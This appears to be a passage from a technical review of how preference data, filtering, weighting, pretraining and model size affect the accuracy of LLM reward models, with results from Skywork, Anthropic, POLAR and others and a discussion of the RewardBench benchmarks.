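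Skywork's researchers made a fairer comparison possible by applying the standard recipe to 39 public datasets separately and then to all 39 together. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives accuracy on 16,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers.

| Training data | Average over seven benchmarks | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Preference mixture from OLMo 2 1B, the best single dataset | 69.4 | 63.1 |
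| All datasets combined | 68.9 | 65.5 |
| RLHFlow mixture, with safety data | 68.9 | 66.2 |
| Preference 700K | 68.7 | 63.6 |
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| RLHFlow mixture, without safety data | 66.2 | 65.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 55,000 votes | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | 61.7 | 69.4 |

Training on all the datasets combined gave a score of 68.9, half a point less than the best single dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* presents this as proof that simply adding more preference pairs doesn't help. The half-point drop means little, since models trained on three similar samples in another experiment by the same team differed by up to 0.6 points. The stronger evidence is that the combined set did no better than an RLHFlow mixture of about 80,000 pairs, even though it contains every other set in the table.

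The two RLHFlow rows illustrate the value of variety. Judging by their names, the versions hold about 80,000 and 78,000 pairs, so roughly 2,000 safety comparisons raised the average by 2.7 points. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes barely changed. The extra pairs helped on benchmarks that tested safety, which the rest of the mixture probably covered poorly.

In the Chatbot Arena rows, the value of a label depends heavily on the test. Going from 55,000 votes to 100,000 raised accuracy on votes from the same website by 2.3 points, a steeper rise than for a doubling in any of the early experiments, while the average over all seven benchmarks fell by 0.8. Votes from ordinary users were the best data in the comparison for predicting what ordinary users prefer, but they look like poor data for spotting errors in mathematics. The two sets come from separate releases, so other differences between them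 may explain part of the 2.3-point gain.

The recipe keeps the training method the same across datasets, but the model makes only one pass over each, so a small dataset also means few updates. HelpSteer2 might have done better with settings chosen for its size.

### How Skywork filtered 40 million pairs

The largest attempt to separate good preference pairs from bad ones started with 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. A language model had written the prompt, the responses or both in over 99% of them. Information requests and programming made up 73% of the pairs, creative writing 4% and role-playing less than half a percent, so even a collection this large had relatively few examples of some uses. The researchers kept 26 million pairs and set aside the other 14 million.

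In the first stage, language models described each pair by its task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators then checked pairs against these descriptions. They could use search engines and language models to verify facts or run code, but had to make the final decision themselves. Their decisions became the "gold" labels.

The researchers repeated the following cycle eight times, starting from the 80,000 pairs of the first Skywork set:

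1. They trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the gold pairs.
2. For the gold pairs that the model got wrong or was unsure about, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool.
3. They showed these new pairs to several language models, together with similar gold pairs as examples, and took a vote.

By the end, the first stage had covered about a million pairs. Fewer than 500,000 of them had gone through full human checking.

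The second stage needed no more human work. The researchers trained a separate reward model only on the gold labels. They kept a pair in the dataset if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best model from the first stage or the language-model judges. They also tried returning rejected pairs to the dataset with their labels reversed.

To measure the effect of filtering, they trained models after each round on the raw pairs and on several filtered versions. The scores below are benchmark averages from an early version of the project with 16 million pairs.

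| Training pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

If the pool grew from 80,000 pairs to about a million, it doubled about 3.6 times. For each doubling of the pool, accuracy then rose by 0.6 points with the raw data, 2.2 with the human-guided filter and 2.7 with the version that had reversed pairs. The filtered sets themselves were smaller than the raw one. It is therefore hard to give a single gain per doubling, even for one team, one pool and one training recipe. In the second stage, another 12 million raw pairs added nothing, while the filtered versions made their largest gains.

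The quality of the human labelling mattered as much as having humans label at all. In a separate test, the same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, the resulting reward model improved by 0.4 points, which is within the noise. When they also saw descriptions of the task and of a good answer, it improved by 1.1 points. With the full procedure, including search and language models, it improved by 3.2 points.

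### Whether quality beats quantity

*Skywork-Reward-V2* concludes that "quality beats volume". In its most striking result, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 filtered pairs, 1.8% of the early 16 million, passed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The curves show that filtered pairs raise accuracy far more than raw ones do. The reason is less clear, and there are at least three possible explanations.

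The simplest explanation is that many raw labels were wrong. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the second-stage filter had kept and with 92% of its reversals. If these rates hold for all 26 million kept pairs and the other 14 million, only about 59% of the original 40 million labels matched human judgement.

By the rule of thumb for noisy training labels, a label that is right with probability q is worth (2q − 1)² of a perfect one. The raw collection would then be worth about 1.2 million perfect labels and the filtered one about 13.5 million. This elevenfold increase is about 3.5 doublings, which would add 3.5 to 6.3 points at the slopes researchers measured for human comparisons. The actual gap between raw and human-guided filtered data after round 8 was 6.8 points. The calculation is rough, because it applies slopes from one kind of test to another and the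 first-stage pool had a different composition. But it suggests that much of the apparent benefit of better labels comes from having more usable information, which the filter increased even though it left fewer pairs.

Random labeling errors should only have slowed the raw curve's rise, so shared errors could explain why it stayed almost flat. Language models supplied many of the public labels, and they may share biases, such as favoring long answers.

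A second explanation is that the filter added information from new human labels. The team reports 2,000 to 3,000 human annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, about as many as in Anthropic's entire static helpfulness dataset. The models on the raw curve were trained without these labels, so the comparison mixes the effect of removing bad pairs with that of adding around 100,000 careful judgements. A fairer test would add the same judgements to the raw data as extra comparisons and measure the remaining gap.

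The filter also used some of the strongest language models of the time as judges. The main 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the filtered data averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, nearly matching the 86.0 that the judges averaged by voting together. Those judges had been trained on far more human feedback than Skywork collected.

Filtering with models alone did much worse than filtering with human guidance, reaching 74.2 after eight rounds compared with 79.0. The lack of human labels may explain only part of this gap, because in the version without people, the judges checked only pairs on which the current reward model disagreed with the label. Pairs on which the reward model and the label made the same mistake were never checked. Sending every pair to the strongest judges would require more judging but might close some of the gap.

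The third explanation is that the filter favoured pairs that resemble the benchmarks. Annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs when they could not decide which response was better. The researchers suggest that their models may do well partly because benchmark pairs also tend to have a clear winner. They removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with any benchmark prompt, and later checks with shorter runs found no further copies. This rules out most copying of benchmark prompts, but the remaining training pairs could still resemble the benchmark pairs.

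Two results suggest that resemblance is not the full explanation. On RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark released after the early version of the project, the final 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.1 and the earlier 70-billion-parameter model scored 76.5. The second result comes from Chatbot Arena votes, which users cast without any guideline about what a good answer should contain. The final model reached 77.3% on these votes, compared with 62.2% for the first Skywork model, which had the same Llama 3.1 base. However, the training pool probably included public votes from the same website, so this test is not fully independent either.

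Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 and the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 73.8, which the paper presents as a sign that good data can make up for a small model. But the smaller model also had far more data. The larger one had learned from the first Skywork set, so if it used about 80,000 pairs, the smaller one had 325 times as many. With the slopes from Anthropic's helpfulness formula, 325 times the data would add 8.7 points and a model 41 times smaller would lose 2.6. The smaller model should then lead by about 6 points, and it led by 1.4. Nobody knows whether those slopes apply to these benchmarks, but the larger quantity of data could explain the lead without any difference in quality. The smaller model also scored lower on both versions of RewardBench, by 8 points on the newer one.

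### Weighting comparisons instead of discarding them

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use the results of training to decide which comparisons should count more, whereas a filter needs a definition of a good pair before training begins. They give each comparison a weight, initially 1, and minimize the weighted sum of the losses. After a stretch of training, they test the reward model on a small trusted dataset, called the target set, and calculate how the loss there would have changed if each training comparison had counted slightly more. They then raise the weights of comparisons that would have lowered the target loss and reduce the others, but never below zero. The calculation runs backwards through many training steps, so it captures effects that build up over time.

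The training data were 155,577 Chatbot Arena votes, and the default reward model had 0.5 billion parameters. One target set contained 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes on expert-level questions. The other contained 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and programming, labeled by qualified annotators or by checking against the correct answer. Separate pairs from each source formed the test set.

On the science and programming test, uniform weights gave a loss of 0.6631, not far below the 0.693 of a model that predicts 50% for every pair. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.5572. If a model were calibrated and equally confident about every pair, that drop would correspond to a rise in accuracy from 62% to 75%. The actual gain could be quite different, because better calibration also lowers loss.

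This comparison uses the same training pairs, base model and random seeds for both models, but the weighted model benefits from 6,796 expert labels that the uniform one never uses. A developer who had those labels could train on them instead. Driss and colleagues tested that option with a base of 33,000 votes and expert sets of several sizes. For every size, the best approach was to add most of the expert pairs to the training data and keep 250 as the target set for the weights. This did better than training on all the expert pairs, so the weights helped beyond what the labels added as training data.

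They also compared weighting with filters that score each pair by its estimated effect on the target and keep only the best. Keeping 90% of the pairs worked fairly well, with test losses between 0.62 and 0.64. Keeping only the top 10% gave losses between 1.0 and 1.8, far worse than guessing. The researchers repeated the remaining pairs to keep the number of training steps the same, so less training can't be the cause. In one filter's top 10%, users had preferred the shorter response in 81% of pairs, compared with 40% in the full dataset. Each pair may have looked useful on its own, but the selection as a whole no longer resembled what the model had to judge, and a model trained on it could easily learn that shorter answers are better.

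Machine-made labels are the clearest example of adding comparisons without raising accuracy. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, choose between responses that users had voted on. It agreed with the users 68% of the time. They then trained reward models on 45,000 human votes, on 110,000 machine labels and on both together, and tested them on expert-level questions. With uniform weights, the human votes alone gave the lowest loss. Adding the machine labels more than tripled the dataset but did not improve the results.

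The main problem is probably that the machine's disagreements with users follow a pattern, which a reward model can learn. Random error is a less likely explanation. In the projects that measured agreement, two people typically agreed about 73% of the time, so the machine matched a typical user almost as often as a second person might have. Learned weights reversed the result, and the mixture of human and machine labels then gave the lowest loss. The test set had only 547 pairs, so small differences between these models would be unreliable.

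Learning the weights takes several complete training runs, but a developer can do this with a small model and reuse the weights for larger ones. Weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In another version, a simple formula predicts each weight from a numerical summary of the prompt and the two responses. The researchers fitted the formula on 45,000 of the 155,000 votes, then used it to weight all of them. The resulting weights worked better than uniform weights at every model size. The formula could also estimate which new comparisons are worth training on as they arrive, but it uses only the text of each pair, so it can't detect a careless labeller.

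## What larger models and pretraining contribute

A larger reward model usually starts from a larger language model, which has learned more during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. If the larger reward model predicts preferences more accurately, the cause could be its capacity, meaning how complicated a scoring rule it can represent. The cause could also be the information it learned in pretraining, since learning some chemistry, for example, can help it give wrong chemistry answers lower scores. Or it may learn more from each comparison.

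If knowledge accounts for most of the accuracy gained from a larger model, a developer could use a small model with longer pretraining as a good, cheaper substitute.

### Telling the causes apart

Researchers could measure the effect of knowledge by saving copies of one language model at several points in its pretraining and training each copy as a reward model on the same comparisons. The copies have the same number of parameters, so any difference in accuracy must come from pretraining. They could measure the effect of capacity by matching a large model stopped early with a small model trained for longer, so that both predict ordinary text equally well. If the large model still judged responses better, capacity itself would matter. They could also vary the number of comparisons to test whether larger models make better use of labels. If so, each doubling would help the larger model more.

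Most size comparisons use whatever family of models is available, without separating the effect of capacity from that of knowledge gained in pretraining. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, controlled for the amount of pretraining text. At Anthropic, they trained language models in the seven sizes that Bai and colleagues later used, each on the same 400 billion tokens. But pretraining the largest took about 4,000 times as much computation as pretraining the smallest, and a larger model generally learns more from the same text, so capacity and knowledge still rose together.

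### Preferences and imitation at different sizes

Askell and colleagues compared two ways of teaching these models to tell good responses from bad ones: ordinary reward modelling on pairs, and imitation, in which a model trains only on the better response of each pair. The imitation model then chooses between two responses by picking the one to whose tokens it assigns higher probability on average.

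Reward modelling was far more accurate than imitation on the three tasks that involved degrees of quality: ranking summaries, picking the most sensible continuation of an event, and judging which of two situations is more pleasant. Its lead on these tasks tended to grow with model size. On tasks with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether code passes its tests or whether an action is morally acceptable, the two methods did about equally well at every size.

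Both methods started from the same pretrained models, so at any size they had the same capacity and knowledge. The growing lead over imitation on ranked tasks must therefore come from the training signal. Large models evidently had an ability to judge quality that imitation failed to bring out, so the gain from size depends on how the developer trains the model after pretraining.

Larger models also reached a lower test loss on every task. The trend was sometimes a clean power law, but on some datasets it steepened in the hundreds of millions of parameters. Bai and colleagues later saw accuracy on summaries change sharply in roughly the same size range. The two observations are not independent, because they come from one lab and used models of the same sizes and some of the same data.

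### Forum votes before human comparisons

For preference pretraining, the stage before the human comparisons, Askell and colleagues built three large sets of pairs:

- 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, ordered by votes and by whether the questioner accepted the answer
- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, ordered by votes
- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages, before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism

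They then trained on small numbers of comparisons from seven tasks: the summaries, the event continuations and five tests of moral judgement. With 500 comparisons, preference pretraining clearly improved models above about 1 billion parameters but had no noticeable effect on smaller ones. With 5,000, it still helped the large models, but less.

Pretraining on cheap preference data widened the gap between small and large models. Anthropic's later helpfulness models all had this pretraining, so it could account for part of their gain from size, although its effect had probably faded by 91,000 comparisons.

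Replacing each ranked pretraining pair with two simpler pairs also raised accuracy, by about 5 percentage points at 500 comparisons and 2 points at 5,000. In the first pair, the better text should score higher with the label "good" than with the label "bad". In the second, the worse text should score higher with "bad".

The researchers suggest that training on ranked pairs teaches the model a detailed ranking, which it must partly unlearn if people's preferences differ. They tested this with 676 made-up symbols in a random order, training models first on a scrambled version of the order and then on the true one. The more scrambled the first order was, the more examples the model needed to learn the second, and beyond a certain point training from scratch would have worked better. Training first on good-or-bad labels worked about as well as training first on a moderately scrambled order. Cheap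 preference data can therefore do harm if it disagrees enough with the labels that follow.

Another test helps separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of learning to use labels. Preference pretraining taught models both to score the better text higher and to predict it token by token. With prediction alone, the models did about as well as with no extra stage, so the benefit didn't come from simply training on a few million more forum posts. With scoring alone, they learned faster at first but later fell behind models that had skipped the stage. Only the combination helped throughout. The researchers suspect that scoring alone encourages shortcuts, such as relying on length, and that predicting the text keeps the model sensitive to its content.

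### Fifteen million votes

Wang and colleagues repeated the idea on a much larger scale with Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They first compared three forums by training a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. On Chatbot Arena votes, the model trained on Stack Exchange reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board reached 62.9%, about the same as the model trained on Stack Exchange as a whole. Votes about mathematics can hardly have taught the model about the everyday topics in Chatbot Arena, so they probably brought out an ability to judge quality that it already had.

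For the main experiment, the researchers collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Each model went through the data once, in 1,536 updates of about 10,000 pairs each, with a learning rate that stayed constant after a short warm-up. They then tracked the loss on test sets from outside Stack Exchange. Adversarial sets contain well-written responses with planted errors or irrelevant content. Objective sets cover code, mathematics, science questions and precise instructions, where one response is verifiably correct. Subjective sets record choices by Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4.

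| Test sets | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (three) | Loss fell as a power law on all | Fell as a power law on all | Fell as a power law on all |
| Objective (six) | Did not improve on any | Fell slightly on two, rose on some of the hardest | Fell on all |
| Subjective (three) | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

The objective results are the clearest sign here that more preference data can't always make up for a smaller model. *AceMath* had found the same in college-level mathematics. To prefer a correct answer to a hard science question, a model has to know the answer or work it out, and votes on other questions won't give it that knowledge or ability. But the contrast was measured in loss, which can rise from overconfidence alone, so it may look sharper than it would in accuracy. The experiment also had no model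 between 7 and 72 billion parameters, so the ability could have appeared gradually anywhere in that range.

In the largest run, the training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, while the size of the updates spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences, but one event in one run is weak evidence for that. A second run with the pairs in a different order would show whether the drop depended on the model or on the data used at that point.

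### Does style explain the flat curves?

The researchers begin their explanation of the subjective results with answer length. Forum voters tend to prefer longer answers, and a reward model learns this quickly. Early in training, the models were right on 82% of held-out forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had won. Accuracy on the first group then barely changed, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data. For the second group, accuracy as well as loss therefore followed the log-linear pattern, although the labels were votes.

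As the models improved, they relied less on length. Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 both tend to favour long, heavily formatted responses. A model that stops rewarding length will therefore agree with them less often, even if it's getting better at judging everything else.

To test whether style alone caused the flat curves, Wang and colleagues combined the difference in reward scores with differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. They fitted the weights to each test set, so every model received the best possible correction for style. If style were the only cause, the correction should have produced steady improvement with both model size and training data.

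Correcting for style revealed a benefit only from model size. After the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on two of the three sets and slightly worse on GPT-4's choices. More training data still didn't help. The results on the trained annotators' choices are even harder to explain by style, because the correction hardly changed them and they showed no trend with data either.

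The correction also rules out general overconfidence as the reason the loss didn't fall, because it rescales each model's scores to suit the test set. The researchers leave the cause open but suspect further conflicts between what forum voters and other judges want. Disagreement among the judges limits how well any model can do and could contribute, but it wouldn't explain why the models stopped short of that limit.

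In another test, a reward model chose the best of 256 responses and a language model graded the choice. With one grader, whose instructions ask for concise answers, results kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. With another, whose instructions ask only for the output that is best from a human perspective, the largest model did best after only 600,000. The same reward model can therefore seem to improve or stagnate depending on the grader's instructions. These instructions also differ in other ways, so concision may not fully explain the gap.

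### Fine-tuning after the forum votes

The forum votes taught the models something about what people like, even though the curves on subjective tests were flat. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three ordinary preference datasets, starting either from the plain language model or from the version trained on forum votes. After fine-tuning, the versions with forum votes were more accurate on Chatbot Arena votes in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.9 points. The models needed the other labels to apply what they had learned from the forum votes to these choices.

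Pretraining on forum votes helped most when the fine-tuning dataset was smallest. Averaged over 18 accuracy tests, it added 2.6 percentage points to the smaller model and 3.3 to the larger one when the researchers fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, which has about 7,000 comparisons. The gains were 1.2 and 1.4 points with UltraFeedback, which has about 100,000 comparisons, and 1.3 and 0.3 with a data mixture from the group RLHFlow. The paper reports these results as relative changes, which look larger. For instance, it reports a rise from 60.8% to 69.3% accuracy on one coding test as 14%.

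The paper gives the last dataset's size as 800,000 comparisons, but the dataset it links to has "80K" in its name and appears to be the RLHFlow mixture of about 80,000 pairs that Skywork's researchers also tested. If so, the forum votes added so little to the larger model there because that dataset's labels were better, not because it had more of them. This doesn't affect the comparison between 7,000 and 100,000.

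The same results show how preference pretraining changes how much a larger model helps. The table gives average accuracy on the eight objective tests, after the correction for style. The last two columns give the differences in accuracy between the two model sizes.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B, no votes | 7B, with votes | 72B, no votes | 72B, with votes | Gain from size, no votes | Gain from size, with votes |
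|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 74.9 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 68.1 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| RLHFlow | 72.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 5.7 | 4.9 |

With 7,000 comparisons and no forum votes, a model ten times larger was only 2.4 points better. The smaller model with forum votes matched the larger one without them. When both models were trained on forum votes first, the larger one led by about 5 points, whichever dataset followed. The larger model seems to have had an advantage all along that 7,000 comparisons were too few to reveal, but that 15 million votes or a better set of comparisons could. The researchers report one result for each combination, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise, but the increase in the larger model's lead from 2.4 to 5.0 points is less likely to be.

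Model size made much less difference on Chatbot Arena votes. The larger model led by 1.4 to 3.1 points, or 0.4 to 0.9 points per doubling of parameters. Anthropic and OpenAI's web-browsing team had measured similar gains per doubling years earlier with quite different models.

### Pretraining without preference labels

Forum votes are inexpensive to collect, but they still require people. POLAR, the method in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, replaces them with a task that a computer can generate in any quantity. Its "policies" are the language models that write the responses. The researchers take the opening of a document and pick two models at random from a pool of 184, some of which are earlier versions of the same model. One model writes two continuations and the other writes one. The reward model is given the opening and one of the first model's continuations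 as a reference, and must score the first model's other continuation above the second model's.

This puzzle contains no information about which continuation is better. People define that in a second stage, by ranking three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best response becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the third. The model always needs a reference when it is used, so it measures how closely a response resembles a good example.

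In tests with models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters, each doubling of the parameter count lowered the loss on the puzzle by about 2.9%. This does not show that better puzzle-solving improves preference prediction. The finished 7-billion-parameter model reached 81.0% accuracy on science and mathematics pairs, compared with 54.8% for the strongest earlier reward models. But models trained only on the human rankings, without the puzzle stage, remained competitive on preference accuracy, so the reference response and the new human labels must account for much of the lead. The earlier reward models also had the reference in their prompt but had not been trained to use it.

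The puzzle stage made a clearer difference when the reward models supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The figures below are average scores on 20 benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter assistant after training with each reward model.

| Training of the reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rankings, no reference | 57.6 | 59.7 | 2.1 |
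| Human rankings with a reference | 59.5 | 60.8 | 1.3 |
| Puzzle stage, then human rankings with a reference | 62.6 | 63.2 | 0.6 |

Here the extra pretraining shrank the benefit of size, and the small model with it did better than the large model without it. The larger model led by only 0.6 points, even though it had also had more ordinary pretraining (4.0 trillion tokens against 2.5 trillion) and nearly four times as much puzzle data. With other assistants, the larger reward model's advantage ranged from 0.6 to 3.6 points, so the effect depends on which assistant the reward model is training.

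This seems to contradict the results with forum votes, where pretraining made size more valuable. The number of labels may explain the difference. Preference pretraining widened the gap between small and large models with 500 comparisons at Anthropic and with 7,000 from HelpSteer2. It narrowed the gap slightly with RLHFlow and clearly with POLAR's 150,000 rankings. Perhaps a large model with few labels has knowledge that it can't yet turn into scores, and pretraining helps it do so. With plenty of good labels, the large model may learn to do this without pretraining, so pretraining helps the small model more. This explanation rests on four experiments that differ in nearly everything else, including what they measured. A single experiment with two model sizes and five or six label counts could test it.

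Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, also do without the pool of models. They make preference pairs from the beginnings and endings of web documents, presumably treating a document's true ending as better than some other one. They report that training on 11 million tokens of mathematical text raised average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points, and accuracy on its mathematics questions by up to 16.1 points. These are the largest gains among the models tested, so a typical gain is smaller. Accuracy on safety and general questions improved too, and the gains appeared across several model families and sizes.

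The 11 million tokens of training data are a tiny amount compared with the 15 million forum pairs, which came to about 30 billion tokens, or POLAR's largest run, which used 3.6 trillion. A language model can't learn much new mathematics from so little data, let alone anything about safety, so the training must mostly have taught it to express existing knowledge as a score.

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) applied the same principle earlier. It trained a reward model on a few human labels, used that model to label more pairs, and then trained it on the pairs it had labelled confidently. Across several model sizes, the results were close to those from training on the same number of human labels. The model's own labels added no new information about people's preferences, so the improvement again came from what the models could already do.

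### Reward models that reason before they score

An ordinary reward model produces its score in a single pass through the network. A reasoning reward model first writes an analysis of the responses, which gives it more computation for each judgement. Size could then matter less, because a small model could do in several steps what a large one does in a single pass, or it could matter more if small models write poor analyses and then base their scores on them.

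The evidence slightly favors the second possibility, because *RM-R1*'s larger model gained more from training than its smaller one. But those gains are relative to each model before training, and answering the question requires comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones at each size.

*RewardDance* (2025) covers a wider range of model sizes, from 1 to 26 billion parameters, though its reward models judge generated images and video. Their scores come from a predicted token instead of a scalar head. The researchers also varied the context given to the reward model, including task instructions, reference examples and written reasoning, and report that larger models and richer context both consistently improved the generated output. This doesn't show whether reasoning helped the larger models more. The researchers also measured the quality of the images and video rather than the accuracy of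 the reward model, so the result is only suggestive for text.

A simple experiment would be to train an ordinary and a reasoning reward model on the same comparisons at each of four or five sizes, and see whether the accuracy gap between them grows with size. The experiment should also compare the compute used for scoring, because a reasoning model that writes several hundred tokens before each verdict may need more compute than an ordinary model many times its size.

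### How much of the benefit of size is pretraining

All the reward models in these experiments began as pretrained language models, so none of the results isolates the effect of model capacity. Indirect evidence suggests that much of their accuracy comes from knowledge gained in pretraining. Training on small amounts of data improved judgement even in areas the data covered little or not at all. For example, votes on mathematics improved results on a test of everyday chat. This would make sense if the models already had the ability and only needed to learn to use it.

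Pretraining on preferences can also substitute for model size, at least when labels are scarce. In the HelpSteer2 comparison, it helped as much as a tenfold increase in parameters. Similarly, Skywork's small models matched much larger ones after training on far more pairs. But size still mattered, as the 72-billion-parameter model kept its 5-point lead after preference pretraining on 15 million votes. That lead could reflect more knowledge from the original pretraining or greater capacity to use it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

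These results add a condition to the claim that large models learn preferences from few examples. The larger model's advantage was smallest with only 7,000 comparisons, and it reached its full size only after preference pretraining or with better data. Large models may need few expensive labels, but this is partly because they were first trained on millions of cheap ones.

The POLAR team may already have the measurements needed to separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. To find good settings, they took language models of 100 million to 924 million parameters with different amounts of pretraining, trained each on different amounts of puzzle data, and recorded the loss. From the results they fitted a formula for the best learning rate, in which a tenfold increase in parameters changes the rate by less than 3%, while doubling ordinary pretraining lowers it by 37%. Studies that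 use one learning rate for a whole family of models are therefore probably safe if every model had the same amount of pretraining, but less so if the larger ones had more. The recorded losses would show directly how much a small model gains from longer pretraining, though only on the puzzle and not on human preferences.

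## Whether the gains carry over to other test sets and to use

Most of the slopes so far come from in-distribution test sets, whose comparisons share their prompts, response sources and annotators with the training data. Developers usually also want a reward model to judge other kinds of prompts correctly, which public benchmarks are meant to measure, and to improve responses when used for best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. A gain on one of these three measures may not appear on the other two.

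### More data on two kinds of test

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* tracked the first two measures for the same reward models. Its four datasets were HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons released by Anthropic), UltraFeedback (where language models wrote and ranked the responses), votes from Chatbot Arena, and SafeRLHF (about 30,000 safety comparisons). The largest reward models had 7 billion parameters. Some started from the plain version of a language model and others from its chat version.

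On in-distribution tests, these two models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones. The chat version had already been trained with RLHF on part of HH-RLHF, but the pattern also held on datasets released after that model, so earlier exposure can't fully explain it.

With HH-RLHF, the models needed only 10% to 25% of the data to reach 95% of their final accuracy, while with SafeRLHF they needed at least half. The HH-RLHF result fits either early saturation or slow log-linear growth. If the final accuracy is 70%, then 95% of it is 66.5%, and the models gain the last 3.5 points over 2 to 3.3 doublings of the data. That is 1.1 to 1.8 points per doubling, about the same as in the experiments of 2020 to 2022.

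On RewardBench, more data often failed to raise the score and sometimes lowered it. The score depended more on which dataset the comparisons came from. UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety, whatever the number of examples. In one case, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Some of the flat curves may be uninformative, though, because most of the models were too weak to show differences on the reasoning questions and the harder chat questions.

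The researchers also flipped 30% of the labels at random. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy, and the paper calls the datasets "extremely noise invariant". These percentages overstate the models' robustness, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model with 70% accuracy would fall to 66.5% if it kept 95% of it, and to about 55%, barely better than guessing, if it kept 79%. The flipped labels also pulled the predicted probabilities towards 50%, which accuracy doesn't measure.

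### What the benchmarks contain

*RewardBench* (2024) is a set of prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected response. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced an alternative, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, with one part based on human votes and another on checkable answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) replaced the original RewardBench with harder questions in *RewardBench 2*. Both newer benchmarks were still in use in September 2026, when *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tested on them.

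| Benchmark | Contents | What makes a response correct | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Hand-checked preferences, or a known fault in the other response, such as a bug | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones | Depends on the domain | 25% |
| PPE, human preference | 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena | One user's vote | 50% |
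| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | An automatic check, such as running code | 50% on pairs |

RewardBench 2 sets the correct answer differently in each of its six domains. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on which response was accurate. A program checks whether a response obeys a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". For mathematics, the researchers took the most common answer from several strong models and checked every item by hand. Safety items follow written rubrics. In the Focus domain, the bad responses answer a slightly altered prompt, so they are off topic for the original prompt. The Ties domain has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

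### Why these scores don't belong on the earlier curves

The accuracy curves from OpenAI and Anthropic show how often a reward model predicted one annotator's choice, so disagreement among annotators kept accuracy well below 100%. Most items in RewardBench 2 have an answer that the researchers verified, so a score near 100% is possible in principle. Its prompts and responses also come from outside the training data of nearly every model tested. A score of 84% on RewardBench 2 therefore measures something different from a score of 72% on Anthropic's helpfulness test.

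Accuracy also depends on how many responses the reward model has to choose from. Suppose a reward model's scores have independent Gaussian errors and it picks the better of two responses 72% of the time. Given one good response and three equally bad ones, it picks the good one only about 50% of the time, because the good response has to score higher than all three bad ones.

Leading models are reported to score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The first version of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 92.5 on RewardBench and 73.1 on RewardBench 2. By the same calculation, moving from two options to four would alone have lowered its score to about 83, so roughly half the drop comes from the format and the rest from harder questions. This is an estimate, because both benchmarks average over categories of very different difficulty.

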